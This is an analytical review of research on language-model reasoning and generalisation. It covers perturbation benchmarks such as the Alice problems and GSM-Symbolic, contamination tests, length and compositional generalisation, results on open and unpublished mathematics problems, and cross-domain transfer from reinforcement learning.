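Sampling noise would almost never produce the largest differences, which are between success rates near 0% and near 100%. The standard error of a success rate is at most 6.5 percentage points with 60 trials and at most about 9 with 30. The evidence is weaker for o1-preview. If each of its two rates comes from the minimum of 30 trials, the 20-point difference between them is less than twice its standard error of about 12 points.

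More trials measure more precisely how a model answers one particular text, but they do not make the result more representative, and each problem had only four to six texts. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always chooses the continuation it rates most probable. A slight preference for 4 over 5 can then look like near-certain failure, so GPT-4's rates may exaggerate how differently it handled the two variations. Nezhurina and colleagues report that other settings left the main pattern unchanged.

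To test whether arithmetic or reading was the obstacle, they kept the opening sentence about Alice's family and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is $N$, so the model must follow the family relations but has nothing to calculate.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is $N+M$, a simple addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is $M+1$, and the model has to work out from "she" that Alice is a girl.

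The researchers ran 60 trials of each variation. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on the control questions, and the large fluctuations mostly disappeared. The third control is the most informative because its variation 3 has exactly the same opening sentence as the original and the same answer, 5, reached by the same sum. The numbers and the addition therefore can't explain why the models failed on the original, which also requires looking at the family from the brother's position and counting Alice among his sisters.

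An earlier version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), also tried family sizes in the sixties. Again, models' performance either fluctuated strongly across variations or they failed on all of them.

Ambiguous wording can't easily explain why a model solves one variation and fails another. It is a reasonable worry because the original question does not say that all the siblings have the same parents, but all four variations have this gap. AIW Friends closes it with an explicit sentence, and reasoning models fluctuated there too. The 2024 version also tested adding "Alice is female", which the pronoun already implies. Average accuracy rose, but GPT-4o was right nearly every time on variations 2 and 4 and did much worse on 1 and 3.

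That last result suggests that the variations may not be quite equal in difficulty. Variations 2 and 4 are the ones with few sisters, and in both the brothers outnumber the sisters. GPT-4's best result, on variation 4, fits this pattern, as do the Colleague Circles results, where o1-preview and o3-mini both did well with $M=1$ and worse with $M=6$. The case with $M=1$ may be easier because Matilda must be Alice's only female colleague, which leaves fewer people to keep track of. The four original variations also change the order of the clauses along with the numbers, so it is hard to say which detail matters. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a systematic bias that a larger set of variations could identify more precisely. However, a small difference in difficulty would hardly account for a fall from 90% to 10%.

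### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 school word problems from the GSM8K test set into templates with slots for names and numbers. It generated 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst sets of variant questions was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the variants, which Mirzadeh and colleagues saw as a possible sign of contamination. But the drop from the original questions to the variants was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

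GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant remarks to grade-school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect how many he has, but o1-mini subtracted them from the total. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini.

The spread between sets is weaker evidence of sensitivity to details than it looks. If a solver had a 20% chance of getting each question wrong, whatever the names and numbers, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Real models find some questions much easier than others, which reduces this kind of variation, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the spread expected from chance. Even so, a range of 12 or 15 points needs a statistical test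 before anyone treats it as a sign of sensitivity to details. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* uses the paper as its case study of gaps in statistical analysis.

The fall below the original scores is harder to dismiss, since random errors would not push 21 of 25 models in the same direction. But all the models answered versions of the same 100 questions, so any quirk in those questions or their templates, such as harder arithmetic, would affect every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers close to the original ranges to avoid making the arithmetic harder, and report that models remained accurate at arithmetic within the new ranges.

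*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-evaluation, tested 20 open-weight models using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. It concluded that the reported drops in performance are often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset, but it also identified some specific failures.

Nezhurina and colleagues criticise GSM-Symbolic for a different reason. In their view, it shows no real breakdown in strong models, perhaps because those models had trained on GSM8K or on synthetic problems like it. If so, templates based on a famous benchmark may not expose a weakness, because training on many similar problems can make a model robust to changes of names and numbers in problems of that kind.

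### Can variants reveal contamination?

Results from the Alice study support this concern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was right nearly every time on all four original variations and on a version that replaced Alice with Bob. But it did badly on AIW Extended, which mentions both Alice and Bob and which nobody outside the project had seen.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original question had leaked into the model's training. They showed that exposure can produce this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original template. Its accuracy rose from near zero to almost perfect on most of the original variations, and it did well on the Bob version, but it still did poorly on AIW Extended. A model can therefore do well on variations of a template without having learned to solve closely related problems, which is a smaller-scale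 example of the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues described. The experiment does not prove that the same thing happened to Claude, which came out only about a month after the original question.

In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination by comparing how sensitive models were to changed details on old and new problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students. They used 500 old problems from 1983 to 2023 and the 30 problems from 2024.

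Each problem has four variants. In the scenario-level variant, one language model picks a new setting, another rewrites the problem sentence by sentence to fit it, and further models check that the core of the problem stays the same. For example, an equation in two unknowns, $x$ and $y$, becomes a problem about two species of plants whose growth rates are $x$ and $y$, but the equation doesn't change. The other three variants keep the original problem and add noise. One introduces typing errors, and the other two append irrelevant text, such as a random string or the words "true is true".

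The score on the variants of one problem is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\min_{j=1,2,3} \mathrm{Acc}(A_j) + \mathrm{Acc}(S)\right)$$

where $S$ is the scenario-level variant and $A_1$ to $A_3$ are the noisy ones. Taking the minimum means that a model gets credit for the noisy variants only if it solves all three, and each got a single attempt. This lowers the score even if the noise has no effect. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of solving any version of a problem. It will solve all three noisy versions only 51% of the time, so its combined score will be about 66%. That would look like an 18% drop, although the model is completely insensitive to the changes.

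Huang and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the old problems and 11.8% on the new ones from 2024, relative to the original scores. They conclude that some of the old problems had leaked into the training data. These averages overstate the difference because four weak models count only towards the first. All four had large drops on the old problems, but they solved none of the 2024 problems in their original form, so they have no percentage drop for that year. Among the twelve models with figures for both sets, the average drop is 19.8% on the old problems and 11.8% on the new ones.

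Eleven of these twelve models had a larger drop on the old problems, as leakage would produce. But the evidence from 2024 is very thin, because there are only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. The reported drop for o1-preview amounts to half a problem, and o1-mini gained one problem. All twelve models also attempted the same 30 problems, so their results are not independent. Three students checked the rewritten versions of the 2024 problems and found them all valid, but the study reports no such check for the 500 older problems. If the rewriting made some of the older problems invalid, the drop on them would be larger even without leakage.

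o1-preview's raw score was 74% on the old AIME problems and 50% on the new ones, while the median human score was about the same in both periods. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new problems may have been harder, since stronger entrants could have kept the human median steady. Models released in early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, may also have seen the 2024 problems in training. ThinkBench therefore gives some reason to suspect that old AIME problems leaked into training data, but its results can't show how much this raised any model's score.

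### From fluctuation to "no real reasoning"

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude from their results that the models lack formal reasoning and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Nezhurina and colleagues make the narrower claim that models often fail to recognise the same structure in different instances of a problem, but they accept that large models sometimes reason about it correctly.

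The evidence better fits the narrower claim that models can solve the problem, but unreliably, sometimes counting Alice and sometimes leaving her out depending on details that should not matter. If GPT-4 had always worked out $M+1$, changing $M$ would have made no difference, so it clearly did not always do so. It may still have done so sometimes, since the better models' written reasoning was generally correct when their answers were.

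The reasoning model s1.1-32B is a version of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on only about 1,000 worked solutions unrelated to the Alice problems, yet it averaged 69.8% on AIW Friends. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it how such relations work. It probably already had most of what it needed, and the training made it write out the steps more thoroughly. However, o3-mini's failures on Colleague Circles show that training a model to write out its reasoning does not guarantee that it will apply a method consistently.

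Nezhurina and colleagues designed Colleague Circles after o1-preview had solved their previous problem almost perfectly, so they were looking for something it could not do. This is a good way to prove that a weakness exists, but we cannot use the resulting scores to estimate how often a model will fail on ordinary questions. They also name the lack of diversity in their problems as a key limitation.

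The results also do not cover the frontier models of 2026, since the newest models in the Alice study and ThinkBench date from 2025. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which set out to test 2026 frontier models on that benchmark, reports no earlier follow-up showing that the weaknesses had gone. Rerunning the original Alice question would reveal little, because it has been public since 2024 and the Llama experiment shows how easily exposure removes the fluctuation. A fair test of current models needs many new templates that stay unpublished until the test is over.

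## Can models solve longer, harder or newly combined problems?

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. A new problem can also be more demanding than the training problems. It may be longer, so the model must repeat a familiar operation more often, as in adding forty numbers instead of ten. It may be harder because it requires an idea that is difficult to find, even if the finished solution fits on half a page. Or it may combine methods that the model learned separately.

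Models fail in different ways on longer, harder and newly combined problems. If a model performs each step reliably, it should lose accuracy on longer problems only because there are more steps to get wrong. A harder problem may require an idea the model lacks, which reliability on familiar steps won't provide. When a problem combines two methods, a model may know both without recognising that it needs them together.

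### Larger, combined and reframed problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a set of tests around this distinction. Software generates the problems from 40 templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, so the researchers control what a model trains on. They borrowed the names of the tests from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. Here is one example of each:

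| Test | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the $n$-letter words that can be made from $n-1$ copies each of a, b and c |

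The usual way to solve the training problem in the last row is to count the words in each case (three c's, two c's, one c) and add the counts. This is impractical for a general $n$. The better method is to count all $3^n$ strings of length $n$ made from three letters and subtract those that need too many copies of a letter. Only the three strings that repeat a single letter $n$ times do, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

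Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems in each setting. In the exploratory setting, they trained on the two lowest levels of complexity and tested on higher ones. Results were best on logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30% and gained 61 points on puzzles of the trained sizes and 53 on larger ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 beyond them. For highest common factors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%, but after training on levels 1 to 4, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%.

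Gains were smaller on compositional problems, which require two skills together. RL improved the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all when they combined common divisors with polynomial roots. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one.

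Some of this shortfall is to be expected. A model that succeeds 70% of the time at each of two skills should solve only about half of the problems that need both. After RL, accuracy on one of the trained skills, pattern matching, was still only 22%. The polynomial example also requires more than its two parts. The polynomials are $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of each polynomial and looked for a match, as it might have learned to do in training, would find none.

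On the transformative problems, accuracy usually stayed near zero. One setting improved by 10 points, but the model's written reasoning showed that it was still using the old method and succeeding on the easy cases. In another setting, which asked for the rank of a matrix, accuracy on the test problems fell from 70% to 40% after RL, while accuracy on the type of problem the model was trained on rose by 56 points.

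One would expect this from RL, since only the familiar method earned rewards on the training problems. The experiment therefore shows that narrow RL can entrench a method, but it does not show that a model trained on thousands of kinds of problem could not find a new one. A second 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same patterns, but Sun and colleagues did not try RL on larger models.

### If the model has learned a reliable step

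Why should writing out the steps help with a longer problem at all? Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, answer that the model can apply one learned step again and again. They consider a task of $T$ steps that a model has never seen whole. It has trained only on single steps, each of which takes the current state of the problem and produces the next $k$ tokens. Their main result bounds the expected loss on the final answer:

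$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ when everything before it is correct, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one token.

The argument for the formula starts from the fact that the final answer can go wrong only if some step goes wrong first. When the model picks a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least $\log 2$, or $(\log 2)/k$ averaged over the step. A step with a small expected loss therefore can't go wrong often. Adding up the probabilities of a first mistake at each step, and assigning each such mistake the maximum loss $B$, gives the bound.

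The factor in front of the sum does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum has one term for each step. If every step carries the same small risk, doubling the number of steps doubles the bound. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so the true risk grows in this way too. More training data reduces the error from having limited data, which grows with $\sqrt{T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples for each step. It does not remove any risk that the best available model would still have, which adds up over the steps.

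The bound is also very loose. If each step has 20 tokens and an average loss of 0.01, the right-hand side for ten steps is about $2.9B$, although the loss can never exceed $B$. The theory explains how errors accumulate, but we can't use it to predict a real model's accuracy.

For that we need the experiments. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to carry out chains of operations on strings of six symbols, such as reversing a string or removing its duplicates. The training sets were of roughly equal size when counted in steps. This table shows accuracy in per cent on new chains:

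| Training chains | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The model trained on three-step chains solved nearly four-fifths of the nine-step chains when it wrote out the intermediate strings, but very few when it did not.

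The model still lost more accuracy on longer chains than accumulated errors would explain. An accuracy of 99.3% on three steps corresponds to about 99.8% per step. If that rate had held, the model would have solved 98% of the nine-step chains instead of 79%, so the steps became less reliable as the chains grew. This is probably because the steps themselves changed slightly. At each step, the model also wrote down which operations remained, and a nine-step chain starts with a longer list than any in its training. Liang and colleagues account for such changes with an extra term in their bound, which measures how much the steps in the new task differ from those in training.

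They tested new combinations by leaving one operation out of every multi-step training chain, so that the models saw that operation only on its own. On nine-step chains, the models scored between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Without written steps, the same models never exceeded 10%. The scores with written steps are far better than OMEGA's results for composition, but the prompt makes this task easier by listing the operations in order, so the model doesn't have to work out which methods the problem needs.

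Accuracy also depended on keeping a full record in the written steps. When the researchers removed the operations still to be done and the current input, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. These findings all concern supervised training on visible steps, and the theory does not cover RL.

### If the model has learned a cue

A model can also get every training example right without learning the step. Suppose the training data consist of all strings of 0s and 1s up to length four, and the rule is "some 0s followed by the same number of 1s". Only 01 and 0011 fit the rule. A model that memorises these two strings makes no mistakes in training but rejects every longer string that fits.

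Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use this example to explain a risk in long chains of thought. A model can see everything it has written so far. If something elsewhere in that text happens to predict the next step throughout the training data, and is simpler to use than the proper rule, the model may learn to use it instead. They prove a version of this for an idealised learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. If the rule it finds in the full text is simpler than every correct rule that reads only the current subproblem, the learner will answer at least one subproblem correctly in its training context but wrongly when given that subproblem alone.

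Their remedy is a recursive model, which opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts, an ordinary chain of thought writes out every step in one growing text. A recursive model solves double(2) in its own context, gets 4, squares it in another context, and so on.

Yang and colleagues trained small six-layer models, one ordinary and one recursive, on the same expressions. Both scored at least 99.6% on new expressions with worked solutions no longer than the training maximum of 595 tokens. On solutions up to a quarter longer, the ordinary model fell to 79.0%, while the recursive model scored 99.3%. At one and a half to two times the training length, the recursive model scored 99.6% and the ordinary model 14.2%, which is not much better than guessing because the answer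 is a single digit.

To test what the ordinary model relied on, the researchers added cues to its training data. In one experiment, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. When this was no longer true in the test, the ordinary model still gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time. In another experiment, the final answer depended on whether its position in the text was even or odd, and the model followed the cue in about 90% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to either cue, scored 87.3% and 99.7% in the two experiments.

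The planted cues show that a model can learn to rely on irrelevant text, but they were perfect predictors in training, and real data would rarely contain such cues. The drop on longer solutions is a more natural result, but it could also be caused by input length. The ordinary model had to read texts longer than any it had trained on, whereas the recursive model's separate contexts mostly stayed within the lengths it had trained on. On solutions more than five times as long, some of those contexts exceeded their training length, and the recursive model's accuracy also fell, to 76.4%. Its advantage may therefore come partly from shorter inputs and not only from hiding misleading ones.

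Larger problems can also be unfamiliar in ways other than size. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to find routes on grid maps. The models' performance on larger maps depended heavily on how the maps and the reasoning were written down. Accuracy also fell sharply when the shortest route needed many turns or directions, and further training on maps of that kind largely restored it.

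*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), another small-model study, is the best-known source of the claim that chains of thought reproduce familiar patterns. The researchers trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with another further along the alphabet, and the other shifts the letters' positions. The models did well on combinations like those in training but failed when the combination, the length or the prompt format changed. A little fine-tuning on the new cases fixed this.

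We can't assume that this result holds for large models. A model trained only on two letter operations has nowhere else to learn that one can be applied after the other. Qwen3-4B had extensive ordinary pretraining, and it used operations in chains in which it had never practised them. The training examples also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from pretraining. Still, Qwen3-4B's result shows that a model that writes out its steps need not fail on new combinations.

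### How large models cope with larger puzzles

Sun and colleagues also used OMEGA's templates to test frontier models of 2025, whose training data are secret, on increasingly large problems. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini all scored near full marks at the lowest complexity levels, but their scores fell towards zero at the highest.

On a problem about distributing letters among containers, allowing 32 attempts raised success to nearly 100% at low levels but did not improve it at level 6. An ordinary program solves the level-6 example by tracking only 36 intermediate states, so the full calculation would easily have fitted into the models' output.

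Arithmetic slips were only part of the explanation. For matrix-rank problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, another model classified each line of the reasoning as calculation, guesswork or neither. Calculation fell from about 65% of the text at the lowest difficulty level to below 40% at the highest, and guesses took its place. The remaining calculations were, if anything, more accurate, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to have switched to guessing while its method still worked.

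Sun and colleagues note that their results agree with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that caused much more debate. It used four puzzles that can be made larger: moving a stack of disks between pegs (the Tower of Hanoi), a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing with a small boat, and rearranging stacked blocks. Beyond a certain size, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed to zero, and near that point they began to write less reasoning instead of more.

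*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply to the study, set out critics' two main objections. One was that the models had to list every move. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, which is more than a model can reasonably print. The other was that some of the river crossings were impossible. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers, but the study still marked models wrong for not finding one.

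The second objection is correct. The first explains failures on very tall towers but not on shorter ones, since eight disks take only 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) later tested both puzzles again and supports both points. When it removed the impossible crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs, so one of the original study's most striking collapses came from its test items. The models still had trouble with towers of about eight disks, which neither objection explains.

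*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dispute by using the Deep Reasoning Dataset, a set of generated problems of adjustable complexity about connections in graphs and planning proofs in ordinary language. Reasoning models again did well up to a certain complexity, after which their performance dropped abruptly. The researchers also compared their problems with real collections of facts and proofs, and found that most real cases were simple enough for the models but a minority were well beyond them. This comparison helps correct a weakness of the puzzle studies, where the size at which a model fails has no obvious relation to the problem sizes people need to solve.

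All of these tests used models from 2025, and none of them establishes where a frontier model of late 2026 would fail.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that models can solve new problems comes from research mathematics. If no human has ever proved a statement, its proof can't have been in a model's training data.

Most of this evidence comes from company announcements. In February 2026 Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open problems in a study of 700 that trace back to the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about points in the plane. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that Fields Medallist Tim Gowers would have recommended the proof to a leading mathematics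 journal without hesitation. In August OpenAI announced ten more results, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

These successes cannot be explained as recall of a known answer if the problems really were open, but that needs checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, did not know about. The August results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

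Such announcements are less informative about how often a model succeeds. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI said each August result cost less than $2,000 but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without getting a result. In October, OpenAI reported attempting about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. About half were unverified at release, so these figures do not yet give a success rate.

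Epoch AI designed *FrontierMath Erdos* (September 2026) to supply one. An Epoch AI researcher chose 68 of the 652 problems listed as open on Bloom's site, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then worked on all 68 without help, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none.

Both sides of the argument can use this result, and I would resist reading too much into the low figure.

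Nobody had solved these problems before, and some may be beyond any known method. The 97% failure rate therefore doesn't measure a generalisation gap, because there is no familiar set of equally hard problems to compare it with. The ranking is also uncertain. A system with a true 3% chance of solving each problem would still solve none of the 68 about one time in eight, so the four zeros don't show that the other systems were much weaker than Astra. The two solutions, produced under fixed conditions, do show that at least one system can sometimes go beyond published results, at a modest cost and without anyone choosing the problem to suit it.

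### Problems with unpublished answers

Evaluators who use a solved but unpublished problem, rather than an open one, know that it can be solved and roughly how hard it was. *First Proof* (2026), a project run by research mathematicians, is based on this idea. In February it released ten questions from the mathematicians' own research, with the answers encrypted online. Anyone could take part, and nobody checked how much help the models received. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct, withdrew its claim to a sixth, and acknowledged some manual interaction with the models.

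The next round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and first tried them on several strong models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The team then tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses built on public models. Each had 24 hours and no further human input. Thirty specialists reviewed the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and each proof received at least two reports.

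Across the four systems combined, seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that needed no more than minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best single system at six or seven problems. Some prominent systems were missing, including Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Husain, 2026, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*).

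The third batch, released on 14 October 2026, allowed human solutions of up to twelve pages and changed the marking. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so that a wrong proof could cost more than a blank page. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions, meaning those that scored at least 0.5:

| System | Correct out of 10 |
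|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize, an open-weight system | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the problems, so its score partly reflects caution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds because both the problems and the marking had changed, so the rise from six or seven to nine is not a reliable measure of progress over those four months.

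When a problem's answer is unpublished, a model can't have read the solution, but it may still be able to adapt a published solution to a similar problem. One problem in the second batch came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a result about the shortest strip of paper that can be twisted into a Möbius band. The problem asked for a similar result about a different class of surfaces. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve it fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. Several of their proofs reused his terminology and labels without citing him.

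This was more than copying, since the old proof did not apply as it stood, but much less than finding the argument from scratch. A mark of "correct" doesn't distinguish adapting a proof from finding a new one. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled results already in the literature. But on another problem, about random processes, one system found a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees, so adaptation can't account for everything the systems achieved.

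The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. The problem on random processes had taken its contributors four to five weeks, while a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a problem's difficulty for mathematicians is not a measure of how far it is from a model's training distribution.

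The referees also noticed that the AI proofs often covered routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the most difficult step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Length was not the main obstacle, at least for proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof provides less evidence about much longer arguments, and it always supplies the statement to be proved. Its organisers say they have no concrete way yet to measure whether a system can come up with a good conjecture or a useful definition, which is often how mathematicians begin to move beyond familiar material.

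## Does reinforcement learning on one kind of problem help with others?

Developers use RL mostly on mathematics and code, because software can mark the answers. But people also ask models about law, medicine and money. If RL on mathematics improved those answers, developers would not need a reliable marking program for every subject. Apart from one navigation task, the main experiments below score answers to set questions, and agents that work in an environment may transfer their skills differently.

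### Released models compared with their starting points

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models that other developers had trained with RL with their base models, the versions they started from, on 16 benchmarks. Four benchmarks cover mathematics, seven cover code, and five, which the paper calls knowledge-intensive, cover medicine (two tests), law, finance and checking statements against tables. Single-attempt accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects that a model's RL had covered, and fell by an average of 3.19 points in other subjects.

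Only ten of the 18 models improved in the subjects they were trained on, and six improved in other subjects. Two models from one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 30 and 25 points in their own subject. Without them, the average change in the models' own subjects is −0.2 points. Their base models had suspiciously low scores. The 7-billion-parameter one solved 0.5% of MBPP's short Python exercises, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same series solved 67.3%. The larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so it probably gave answers in a form that the marking software could not read, and RL corrected this.

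The reverse seems to have happened to Skywork-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code. Its accuracy at checking true-or-false statements against tables fell from 64.2% to 7.1%, although guessing would get about half of them right. So these averages partly measure whether a model answers in the expected format. They also reflect anything else the developer changed between the two versions.

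### Three controlled runs

Hu and colleagues therefore also trained models themselves. They made three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each copy received RL on 40,000 problems of one kind, with the same settings: mathematics, code, or reasoning questions from other subjects. The table shows accuracy in per cent on half of the benchmarks:

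| Benchmark | Before RL | Mathematics RL | Code RL | Knowledge RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
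| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

None of the three models improved significantly on average outside its own subject. Mathematics RL raised accuracy by 3.13 points on mathematics and lowered it by 1.81 points elsewhere, a transfer ratio of −0.58. It still helped with several code tests, but code RL helped little with mathematics.

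Hu and colleagues conclude that skills from mathematics and code do not carry over to knowledge-intensive questions, but the individual scores support a narrower conclusion. All three models lost 5 to 11 points on FinBench and a few on MedQA, but they improved on PubMedQA and hardly changed on LegalBench. The scores are therefore much better evidence that training harmed performance on financial questions than on legal ones.

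A second, longer mathematics run suggests that these scores are too noisy for a difference of a few points on one benchmark to mean much. After one pass through the training problems, the model scored 72.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It had scored 87.1% at nominally the same stage of the first run, and 84.2% before any RL.

The average loss of accuracy outside mathematics also depended on the starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RL on mathematics raised accuracy by 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. With the original model, more training widened the gap between mathematics and other subjects. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.7 points on mathematics and fallen by 0.3 points elsewhere. After 1,000 steps, it had risen by 5.3 points on mathematics and fallen by 1.4 points elsewhere.

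Training on a mix of subjects did not improve performance in all of them. Hu and colleagues trained another model on 13,333 problems of each kind. It gained 1.9 points on code over the starting model but lost 3.6 on mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge. The loss in mathematics is unlikely to be due to too few mathematics problems, because the longer mathematics-only run had already gained 2 points after a similar number. However, the researchers had not tried to find a good mixture, and the noise in MATH-500 also affects this comparison.

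### Do shared reasoning patterns explain the transfer?

Hu and colleagues argue that RL helps with a new subject if it calls for similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark problems and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, setting up the problem, calculating or checking. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of steps of type $i$ in two subjects, the Jeffreys divergence between the subjects is

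$$J(p,q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure is zero when the shares are identical. It was 0.18 for mathematics and code, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 for code and knowledge.

This fits the transfer from mathematics to code but leaves other results unexplained. The divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why mathematics RL helped with code more than code RL helped with mathematics. Knowledge RL also produced a significant gain in mathematics while lowering average accuracy on the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the essential parts of structured reasoning. That could explain the gain in mathematics, but not why the model got worse at the kind of question it was trained on.

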